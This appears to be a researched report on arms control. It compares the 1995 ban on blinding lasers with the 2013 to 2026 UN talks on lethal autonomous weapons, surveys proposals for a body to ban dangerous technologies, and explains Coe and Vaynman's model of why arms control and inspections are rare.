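The protocol defines blindness narrowly. The damage must be irreversible and leave the victim with vision worse than 20/200 using both eyes. A person with such poor vision has to stand within 20 feet of something that most people can make out at 200 feet. The protocol also covers only harm to "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. Read literally, this leaves out a laser designed to blind soldiers looking through binoculars.

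Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and damage the optics on enemy tanks. They may also dazzle people, temporarily overwhelming their sight. A lawful laser that incidentally blinds someone does not break the ban, but members must take all feasible precautions to avoid this, including training their troops.

Developing, making and owning the weapons remain lawful. The protocol does not provide for inspections, declarations of stocks or a body to investigate complaints.

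### Why governments agreed on lasers

The lens of the eye concentrates light on the retina, so a laser beam too weak to burn skin can destroy someone's sight from a great distance. The beam is silent and can be invisible, and goggles block only the wavelengths they are designed for. Sweden and Switzerland raised the danger at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then brought together eye doctors, laser specialists and military officers to study it.

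Some people found a ban strange, since soldiers may lawfully kill one another and most people would rather be blind than dead. Supporters replied that armies would add lasers to their guns without giving up the guns, so just as many soldiers might die and others would lose their sight. They also pointed out that many wounds heal, while surgeons cannot repair a destroyed retina. Similar reasoning lay behind the 1868 ban on exploding bullets.

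By 1995 blinding lasers existed only as prototypes and in very small numbers. American companies had developed several, including one mounted on a rifle, and a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser at arms fairs. The US government had resisted a ban for years. It changed its policy in September 1995, about six weeks before the protocol was ready, and cancelled the rifle-mounted laser in October.

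The armed forces gave up very little by agreeing. They kept all their other lasers and could already stop enemy soldiers with bullets. They also had reason to fear the weapon, because a cheap device that blinds pilots would greatly help a weaker enemy or a terrorist group. The negotiators had waited for a specific weapon and described it, as Western governments recommended when they rejected the general ban proposed in 1975.

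### How well the laser ban has held

There has been no confirmed wartime use of a laser weapon designed to blind people since 1995. The Chinese company reportedly made about twenty of its lasers and then stopped.

Weaker lasers have caused more trouble. In 2018 the United States accused China of injuring the eyes of two American pilots near Djibouti, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some of its sailors. American troops in Iraq injured several people on their own side with dazzlers meant for drivers at checkpoints. None of these cases clearly broke the protocol, because its ban depends on what a laser was designed to do.

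The ban on blinding lasers has a good record, but no army badly wanted the weapon. Armed forces are now fielding much stronger lasers that burn through drones. A commander who deliberately aimed one at soldiers' eyes would be ignoring the duty to take precautions, but the main ban covers only lasers designed to blind.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

CCW members decided in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. Earlier that year several organisations had started the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, had asked governments for a moratorium. Experts met informally in each of the next three years, and in 2016 members set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

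The experts struggled to define autonomous weapons. Since 2012 the United States has used a broad definition that covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself once activated. That includes ship-defense guns that shoot down missiles automatically, which entered service around 1980, and an Israeli drone that can circle over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dive into it.

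China proposed a much narrower definition. To count, a weapon would have to be lethal, work without any human involvement from start to finish, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately, and learn by itself in ways that go beyond what people expect. Few generals would want such a weapon, so armies would give up almost nothing by accepting a ban, and it would not affect the weapons they are buying. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but did not propose banning their development.

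The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft the expert group had provisionally accepted by that December, is closer to the American definition. It describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Because the draft joins these verbs with "and", a government could argue that the definition excludes its drone if a person identifies the target and the software selects and engages it.

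The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chairman (UN, 2026). The report contains elements for a possible agreement but leaves open whether that agreement would be legally binding.

### Banning some weapons and regulating others

A ban on every weapon that fits the broad definition would outlaw guns that navies have relied on for decades, so it has little chance of being agreed. Most supporters of a treaty now want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The version the ICRC proposed in 2021 would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, as well as all those that target people.

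For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would limit the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Militaries could use them only where there are no civilians, and a person would have to supervise them and be able to step in. A navy could keep its missile-defence gun under these rules, but an army could not release a drone over a city to look for people who seem to be fighters.

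In 2023, Argentina, the Philippines and twelve other sponsors submitted a draft protocol on autonomous weapons, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The same year, the United States and several allies offered draft articles that mostly restated what the laws of war already require, for example that nobody may use a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

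### The arguments for binding rules

The number of pilots limits how many remotely piloted drones an army can fly at once. One person could launch thousands of autonomous drones, so the size of an attack would depend mainly on how many the attacker could afford. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons. A treaty would not bind criminals, but it might keep governments from developing cheap, reliable models that criminals could later steal or copy.

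Supporters of a ban also worry that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. Someone who launches one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Software that recognises armed men in training pictures may mistake a farmer carrying a tool for an armed man. A human pilot can make the same mistake, but every drone with the same software may repeat it until somebody notices. Opposing systems could also react to each other faster than their commanders can intervene.

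If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that the commander remains accountable because "you cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law." But courts usually convict commanders of war crimes only if they intended the crime or knew enough to prevent it. Opponents of new rules answer that existing law covers a commander who releases an unreliable weapon in a crowded place. This is a good answer for a reckless launch but a weaker one when a careful launch goes wrong for reasons nobody foresaw, although the commander's country might still owe compensation.

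Hinds also objects to ever letting an algorithm decide who dies, and calls this a problem that better technology can't fix. For people who agree, evidence about accuracy does not settle the matter.

### The arguments against

The United States has long argued that autonomy could spare civilians. An autonomous weapon can keep checking its target until impact, and it can hold fire without risking a soldier's life. It could also keep working after jamming cuts its radio link, whereas an army that loses contact with a piloted drone might shell the whole area instead. These benefits are plausible, but armies publish very little about how often their software is wrong. Cheap, accurate weapons may also lead an army to attack more often.

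Opponents add that the technology is dual-use. The cameras, chips and recognition software in an armed autonomous drone are much like those in drones that inspect crops. Rules that apply only to finished weapons would not restrict farmers, but would let a country keep most of what it needs to build the weapons quickly.

Inspection is the hardest problem. Two drones can be physically identical even if one needs an operator to approve each attack and the other is set to attack on its own. An inspector might have to read the software to tell them apart, and reading it could reveal how to fool the weapon. The owner could also load different software after the inspector left.

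Armies could keep a secure record of who approved each attack for investigators to examine afterwards. This would help most in armies that want to obey the rules, because a government that had broken them would control the evidence and could refuse to hand it over.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

CCW members opened their seventh review conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Secretary-General Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement by the end of the year, and the ICRC wanted governments to draft binding rules within twelve months. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding protocol.

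In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign founded in 2013, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Midway through the conference, it raised its count to 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, so some may have been less committed than the campaign's headline suggests.

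The CCW has 128 members and decides by consensus, so one member's objection could stop even a large majority from starting negotiations. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites a Politico report that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that delegates continued their discussions informally to get around its veto.

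Russia argued that the existing laws of war already govern these weapons. The United States proposed discussing voluntary guidelines for five years. Israel also opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had also resisted binding measures. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts.

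*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened during the week. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account is unusually detailed. A clear majority had first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other delegates had proposed alternatives to both "negotiate" and "protocol". On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed to understand, and during the night the treaty's supporters gave up the word "protocol".

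At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still called on members to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

An hour later, on 21 November, delegates announced that they had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and members will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The delegates did not ban any weapon or agree to a moratorium while the talks continue.

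The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one. Since 2023 the experts had been working on "a set of elements of an instrument", the wording of the earlier decision reproduced in UN (2025). Now they are supposed to produce the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC said it regretted the outcome.

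Løvold blames the consensus rule and thinks governments serious about a treaty must now pursue one elsewhere. The rule let Russia and the United States weaken a text that most members wanted. But members adopted the laser protocol by consensus in the same forum, when no major power cared enough about the weapon to block a ban.

Governments could negotiate without the countries that object, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could have much stronger terms and might put pressure on companies and allies. It would probably not bind the United States, Russia or Israel, and fear of a well-armed neighbour can lead members to leave. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

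### Is the laser ban a fair precedent?

Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that the ban on blinding lasers was a good model for autonomous weapons. It said that people found both weapons abhorrent and that both could spread to armed groups. Governments had banned blinding lasers despite many of the objections raised against a ban on autonomous weapons, including that existing law was enough. The organisation accepted that autonomous weapons would change warfare far more than lasers, but thought this made an early ban more urgent.

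Crootof replied that autonomous weapons mostly lacked the features that had made the laser ban possible. Blinding lasers were a narrow type of weapon that armies did not rely on, while autonomy is a capability that engineers can add to many weapons.

The laser ban was easier to define, although it too depends on intention. Engineers can usually tell whether they are designing a laser to destroy eyesight. Governments still have to agree on how much a person must do before an autonomous weapon's attack counts as a human decision. The latest draft has narrowed this disagreement but does not settle which weapons to prohibit.

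Neither ban would be easy to check, but a ban on autonomous weapons would be harder. A captured laser's power and wavelength would give experts some idea of its purpose, and doctors would notice a group of soldiers with burned retinas. A bomb crater looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. The laser ban has worked without inspectors because hardly anyone was tempted to cheat, so it is weak evidence that a ban without inspectors would work for autonomous weapons, which armies want.

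The two cases differ most in military value. An army can fight in much the same way without blinding lasers, but one that gives up autonomous drones may lose the use of its drones whenever the enemy jams their radio links, and it may need many more pilots. This is one reason arms control researchers find drones hard to control by treaty.

Crootof's argument is stronger on whether a ban is likely to succeed, but Human Rights Watch has a point about timing, because governments were able to judge the laser from prototypes and medical evidence without waiting for thousands of soldiers to be blinded.

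### What is left to pre-empt

When the talks began, campaigners could describe fully autonomous weapons as a future technology, although some weapons in service already met the broad definition. UN experts reported in 2021 that a Turkish-made drone might have attacked retreating soldiers in Libya in 2020 without a link to an operator. They did not establish whether it had chosen its own targets or killed anyone.

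In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that keep following a target after jamming cuts their connection. The operator chooses the target, such as a tank, and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. But the same camera and processor could also do much of the searching for the next target.

Activists told the Associated Press that armies have used drones that can strike targets independently, but only in a few cases so far. NPR reports that people, often far away, still control the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. The UN attributes 80 per cent of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones, which shows how quickly drones have spread but not how many attacks were autonomous.

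A ban on all autonomous weapons would therefore come too late to be pre-emptive. But a ban on only those that target people could still come before armies adopt them widely, though perhaps not before their first use. Most armies would not have to give up weapons they depend on.

Waiting until 2028 is riskier for autonomous weapons than a similar delay would have been for blinding lasers. Armies had to build the lasers, which gave other countries some chance of noticing. But an army with thousands of piloted drones may be able to make many of them autonomous with a software update, so new autonomous weapons could enter service before negotiations finish.

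## Proposals for a permanent body to ban dangerous technologies, 2000 to 2026

Governments talked about autonomous weapons for thirteen years before they agreed to draft an accord. Since 2000, several writers have proposed ways to avoid starting over with each new technology, ranging from abandoning whole lines of research to holding regular meetings of experts.

### Giving up knowledge or regulating it

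Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for abandoning some research in an essay for Wired (2000). Joy feared genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ can multiply, and so might microscopic machines that consume living things. Joy doubted that defences would help, since an artificial immune system against such machines, for example, might itself attack the natural world.

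The remaining option was "relinquishment": not developing the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge. Joy's models were the American renunciation of biological weapons and the biological and chemical weapons conventions. The conventions were awkward models because they ban weapons but not most research. Joy also wanted verification like that for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale. However, the biological weapons convention had no inspectors. Joy did not explain in the essay who would decide which knowledge to give up.

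James Hughes of Trinity College in Connecticut shared Joy's fears but thought bans would never work. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), he argued that governments had never managed to prohibit a dual-use technology completely, because they wanted its benefits. This is a good objection to Joy's limits on knowledge but a weaker one to banning a weapon, since a general-purpose criterion can outlaw germ bombs and still allow vaccines.

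Hughes wanted international agencies that could monitor laboratories and companies, backed by penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. Because dangerous biological work can be done in a small room, inspectors would need a lot of automated help. Hughes cited a proposal to put electronic locators in machines that make DNA, program the machines not to make the DNA of dangerous germs, and sell them only to approved laboratories. Analysts would also search scientific journals for worrying research, and reviewers could remove dangerous details before publication. Hughes wanted all this in place before any threat appeared.

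### A single treaty

Wilson (2012), in *Emerging Technologies*, proposed a single treaty to regulate bioengineering, nanotechnology, AI and geoengineering (deliberately altering the environment to counter climate change) while letting safe development continue. A body of experts would act as regulator. Each country would pass laws on matters such as laboratory safety, the release of engineered organisms and the sale of DNA-making machines, and would face significant penalties for failing to comply. Wilson wanted every country to join so that scientists could not move risky work to an unregulated one.

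In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (2013), Wilson and Baum looked for an organisation that could produce such a treaty. The UN General Assembly has the authority, but only governments and certain UN bodies can put items on its agenda. The World Health Organization had concluded just one treaty, on tobacco, and AI and geoengineering are outside its mandate. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, then had 34 members, compared with the UN's 193.

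Wilson and Baum thought the best option might be a new body that would study the technologies first and draft a treaty later. They modelled it on the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which includes both governments and campaign groups and drafted the convention on trade in endangered species. They admitted that many governments were tired of treaties, and that it might take an imminent threat or a catastrophe to change their minds.

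### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and making states cooperate. Bostrom leaves open whether this is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

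A black ball could cause damage in several ways. It might let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, so that even a tiny number of people willing to do it would be too many. It might give a powerful state a reason to strike first, as nuclear weapons would if nobody could hide any from a surprise attack. It might give millions of people an incentive to do slightly harmful things that add up to disaster, or it might carry a risk that everyone overlooks.

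Bostrom calls a general halt to technological development "exceedingly unpromising", partly because permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe, but he supports avoiding particularly dangerous lines of work. If the danger comes from states, a strong enough global institution could forbid them all to use the technology destructively. For nuclear weapons, it could order every country to dismantle its arsenal and then inspect as intrusively as necessary.

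Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build such an institution if they waited until a black ball appeared, because international negotiations can drag on for decades even when everyone accepts the danger. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet they achieved only limited disarmament.

### Standing bodies and expert forums

Trager also wants institutions in place beforehand, but with a smaller role. Well-funded standing bodies would monitor new technologies and propose responses to governments. They might recommend banning some technologies and restricting others to a small group of countries. For genetic engineering, Trager would start with mandatory global rules, because a customer turned away by one DNA supplier can go to another that does no checks.

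Shaw and colleagues define anticipatory arms control as seeking restraint before a technology is militarised or hard to restrict. The most recent proposal is also the most modest. It is for a standing forum where AI developers, governments and weapons experts can compare what they know, which would support existing treaties but have no power to ban anything. The proposal comes from the organisers of an April 2026 conference in Pacific Grove, California, where more than 100 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and elsewhere discussed how AI might affect nuclear and biological dangers. After the conference, the organisers published seven principles, one of which is that humans must keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. They plan a second conference for April 2027.

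None of these writers offers a working plan for a body that bans each new weapon for everyone. Joy wanted bans but proposed no institution to choose them, while Hughes and Wilson wanted strong institutions that would mainly regulate. Bostrom describes an institution with the necessary power but does not say whether the world should create it.

### How a body with the power to ban might work

Somebody would have to nominate technologies for a ban. A government is unlikely to nominate a weapon it is secretly developing, so independent scientists should probably be able to make nominations too. These scientists would sometimes miss important technologies. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, recalls that Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers used the work for their stealth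 bomber.

Nominating a technology for a ban could also spread knowledge of how to make it. Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard discovers how to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Szilard can't persuade colleagues to stop publishing related work without explaining the danger, but explaining it would reveal the method. A body that banned technologies might have to hear some evidence in private, which would make its decisions harder for outsiders to trust.

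The members would also need a threshold of harm. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He was defining a term for a philosophical hypothesis, and the threshold would be far too high for a weapons treaty. Fifteen per cent of today's population is more than 1.2 billion people, so nerve gas would not qualify. Wilson's standard, an event that kills millions, is more practical. Any threshold should count repeated use, because a bomb that destroys one city could still devastate civilisation if hundreds of people were each able to make one.

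Adam Thierer, who advocates letting people innovate without prior permission, sets a different test in *Which Emerging Technologies are “Weapons of Mass Destruction”?* (2016). He would consider precautionary rules when the threatened harm is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Requiring immediate harm would rule out most pre-emptive bans, including one on mirror bacteria, which are probably at least a decade away.

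Voting rules would largely determine whether the body ever acted. Wilson expects governments to want a veto over the experts. If every country had one, the body would probably stall, as the autonomous weapons talks did. The strongest countries might not join if a simple majority could impose bans. One compromise would let the experts suspend work on a technology for a year unless three-quarters of members objected. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the same majority to stop a challenge inspection.

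A right to opt out, like the one in the Soviet draft of 1975, would make joining easier. The harm from an opt-out depends on the technology. A country that kept blinding lasers would mostly endanger its enemies in war, but if one country allowed careless work on a germ that could kill billions, restraint everywhere else would achieve little.

Bans also need a rule for ending them. A fixed term can end at the wrong time, as the Hague balloon ban did when it expired just as aircraft were becoming useful. The body could instead keep a ban in force until members vote to lift it, and require them to review new evidence every few years. Even if countermeasures probably work, Trager would restrict a technology's spread until governments know that they do. This is sensible for drones, because armies can test defences against them on a firing range. It would be much harder for a contagious organism,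 because testing a defence might require making the organism.

The proposals differ most on enforcement. Joy relied partly on scientists swearing an oath and reporting violations, while Hughes would go as far as war. Bostrom suggests that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons in case a country tried to rebuild an arsenal. Using force against a nuclear-armed country could cause the kind of disaster the ban was supposed to prevent. Exposing violations, imposing sanctions and controlling key supplies are more realistic, but a determined great power might put up with them.

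### A simple rule for deciding

A body with this power would have to compare the danger of a technology with the cost of banning it. A simple rule is to ban the technology if

p × r × L > B + c

Here p is the chance of a catastrophe without a ban, r is the share of that risk the ban would remove, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. B is the benefit people would forgo under the ban, and c is the cost of enforcing it. All of these must cover the same period, and L, B and c must use the same units.

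The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that p is 0.01, L is 1,000 and B + c is 3.

| r | Expected loss avoided (p × r × L) | Net gain after subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | −1 |
| −0.2 | −2 | −5 |

A ban is worth having if it removes half the risk but not if it removes only a fifth, even when the danger is the same. Supporters therefore have to show both that the weapon is terrible and that a ban would remove enough of the risk.

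The last row describes a ban that makes the world more dangerous. Suppose honest countries stop developing the weapon and its defences while one country cheats and carries on. If the chance of catastrophe then rises from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent, r is −0.2. Such a ban would be a mistake even if it cost nothing, and the harm would grow with L. Hughes warns that a complete ban on work with smallpox or anthrax would hold back vaccines and leave countries exposed to those that cheat or never sign.

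The Biological Weapons Convention avoids part of this problem by allowing protective research, and American nuclear weapons limited the danger from Soviet cheating. A negative r is more likely if the banned weapon is decisive and nothing else can deter its use.

The hardest number to estimate is usually p. If p could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1, a ban with an r of 0.5 would avoid an expected loss of between 0.5 and 50. The length of the period also matters. Trager calculates that a 1 per cent chance of destruction each year becomes a chance of more than 99.99 per cent over a thousand years.

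Responding to Bostrom in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson said he had yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming more able to do great damage. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely, extreme cases leads to bad policy. That is a fair warning about the rule, because a big enough L can make almost any ban look worthwhile. But a weapon that nobody has built has no record of attacks, so a body that waited for such data could not act early.

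### Lost benefits

The most obvious drawback of a ban is losing the good the technology might have done. Hughes points out that biotechnology could protect people from natural epidemics as well as from weapons, and that new technologies might help people survive climate change or an asteroid impact. Hughes suggests that, over several decades, giving up such technologies could be riskier than developing them. B in the decision rule may therefore include catastrophes that a ban would leave people unable to prevent.

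This objection is much stronger against stopping a whole field than against stopping one dangerous step. Bostrom gives the example of research on using lasers to enrich uranium, which, if it succeeded, might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but could also make it easier to produce material for bombs in a small plant. Thierer opposes broad controls on AI and robotics but accepts that international limits on some "killer robots" are worth investigating.

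### Surveillance and concentrated power

Verification could require watching a great many people. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software alerts officers to suspicious activity, and they can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of global economic output.

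Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could also help a dictator crush opposition. One safeguard would be to require several independent parties to approve each use. He adds that a system designed carefully in calm times might be less dangerous than one a frightened government builds in a crisis. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on safeguards that nobody has tried on this scale and that a later government could remove.

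Most weapons bans would not need anything like Bostrom's tags, which are for technologies that individuals could use to cause mass destruction. If only a large state can build a weapon, inspectors can concentrate on governments, military suppliers and a few big companies. The objection is therefore much stronger for germs that someone could make in a garage than for a large fleet of military drones.

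Leading states might also use the body to ban weapons that help weaker countries while exempting their own, or to restrict a technology once their companies were ahead. Companies have used bans for their own benefit before. Sandberg notes that Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. Hughes reports that critics of the body that sets international food standards say it consults companies far more than public health groups.

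Shaw and colleagues warn that a process run mainly by powerful Western states and their richest companies would lack legitimacy. They want the people who will live under new rules to help shape them. Applying the same rules to all members, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, would help with legitimacy, but the strongest countries have less reason to support a body they cannot control. This is partly why Trager prefers a non-proliferation regime for autonomous weapons, although that would mean giving up on a total ban.

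### The technology completion conjecture

Some critics think bans are futile because someone will eventually build whatever can be built. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy that these technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight made more sense. Bostrom has stated the idea more carefully as the technology completion conjecture. As Sandberg quotes it, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops.

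The number of people who might act gives the conjecture some support. Suppose 20 laboratories independently consider making a dangerous organism, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. With 100 laboratories it is over 99 per cent. Sandberg calls this the unilateralist's curse and concludes that agreement among many actors is unstable without better coordination. A ban can help by requiring laboratories to share their evidence and punishing those that go ahead alone.

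Bans can still be useful even if the conjecture is true. It concerns what a civilisation is able to do, and a country that knows how to make a germ bomb can still decide not to. The conjecture also doesn't specify when a technology will arrive. If a ban delays a weapon by ten years and researchers develop a good defence in that time, the world is safer when the weapon arrives.

Bostrom and Sandberg therefore recommend differential technology development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to those that protect against them. Sandberg puts more emphasis on speeding up the protective ones, because a single willing funder can pay for a vaccine even if everyone else declines. But Bostrom warns that this offers no lasting solution if attacking remains easier than defending.

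## Research on why arms control is rare and when it can be checked, 2019 to 2026

Most proposals for a permanent body assume that governments could tell whether countries were obeying a ban. Since 2019, several political scientists have studied when this is possible and why governments so rarely agree to limit weapons.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman ask why countries so often refuse to let rivals inspect their weapons. They point out that when two rivals both build up their forces, they often end up with much the same balance of power and less money, so both would gain from a deal to avoid the buildup. The usual explanation for the lack of deals is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but a country that wants to prove its honesty can allow inspections.

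### A model of arming and monitoring

In their model, two countries bargain repeatedly over something they both want, such as territory. One of them might secretly build a new weapon, which would let it demand more. Its rival can put up with this or respond with something costly, such as war, sanctions or a build-up of its own. The two countries can also make a deal, in which the country that might arm gets better terms for as long as its rival detects no work on the weapon.

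If the rival relies only on its own intelligence services, a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols mean the following:

- δ is how much a country values the next period compared with the present one, and is less than 1;
- λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon;
- τ is the chance that the rival detects the work if it has not yet succeeded;
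- S is what the two countries together save by avoiding the arming or conflict that would follow if the deal collapsed;
- k is the cost of one period of secret work;
- W is what the arming country could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon;
- V is what it would get if its rival caught it and the deal collapsed.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the likely gain from the weapon minus the cost of the work. The left side is the expected loss, where S is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance and the square brackets give the chance of losing that reward. A country that cheats loses the reward if the rival notices the work. It also loses the reward if the weapon succeeds, because the model assumes that a country with a new weapon reveals it to bargain.

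Suppose that δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, S is 0.8, k is 0.1 and W − V is 5. If τ is 0.2, the deal fails because the expected loss (0.21) is smaller than the temptation (0.375). If τ is 0.7, the expected loss rises to 0.55 and the deal holds. The break-even value of τ is about 0.44, so the deal can hold even when the rival's intelligence is far from perfect.

The formula partly supports early bans. When nobody knows how to build a weapon yet, λ is small. If it is 0.05 in this example, the deal holds even with τ at 0.2 (0.18 against 0.14). But under a total ban, a successful cheat would be the only country with the weapon, so W − V may be large. If it is 7, with λ back at 0.1, τ has to be about 0.71 for the deal to hold. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that limiting a country skilled in nuclear technology to a hundred bombs takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because cheating matters more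 when the permitted number is zero. A pre-emptive ban may therefore be easiest to keep at first and become harder as the science advances.

### When inspections reveal too much

If intelligence is not good enough, the country that might arm can admit inspectors, who raise the chance of detection. But the inspectors may also learn where its forces are weak. A deal with inspections therefore has to meet another condition:

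1 + δA − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here A is what the monitoring country could expect from a conflict after learning what the inspections reveal. The left side adds up what each country could get by breaking the deal, and the right side is the total available for them to divide over all future periods. If A rises too far, the monitoring country would rather use its new knowledge than keep the deal. The other country foresees this and refuses to open its sites.

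In the example, the two countries have 20 to share. Suppose W is 10 and V is 5, so the monitoring country would get 14.2 if the deal collapsed. The condition fails once inspections raise A above about 14.6, an improvement of only 3 per cent.

Coe and Vaynman's model expresses the transparency-security trade-off mathematically. In it, a deal with inspections is possible only if some level of monitoring is thorough enough to deter cheating but still safe for the inspected country. The results are similar when both countries can arm.

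They also show that without the trade-off the countries could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This result depends on simplifications. In the model, monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm, and enough inspection can make detection certain. That is plausible for a missile factory but doubtful for a small laboratory or a piece of software.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

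Coe and Vaynman apply the model to three periods whose arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Their most surprising case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing UN inspectors. American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein feared the inspections would help the United States overthrow him.

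Saddam had good reason to fear that inspections would put him in danger. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to search the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected him. Almost all the obstruction happened at such sites, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the danger.

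The pattern fits the theory very well. Coe and Vaynman also claim that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off, but this is harder to accept. The United States had wanted Saddam gone for years, and it invaded before inspectors had finished their work, even though they could enter the palaces by then.

In treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and journalists could count them. The British navy thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for this purpose. A ship might be somewhat heavier than the treaty allowed, but a large excess would have been obvious. The limits held down spending on big ships until the mid-1930s, when Germany and Japan abandoned them.

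Armies and air forces were harder to control, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers and any country with conscription could expand its army quickly. France wanted inspections to keep watch on Germany. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its military stocks were, which the navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The British feared that France would then stop trusting their promise to defend it. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

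Coe and Vaynman think inspections would have worked, because British and French officials believed that Allied supervision of Germany had worked in the 1920s. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives a less encouraging account of the same inspections. Many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both civilian and military goods, and one firm made artillery while pretending to make railway equipment.

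A 1951 CIA report described the trade-off: thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but expose more American secrets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit the agreement to satellites, which by then could monitor missile silos without anyone visiting them.

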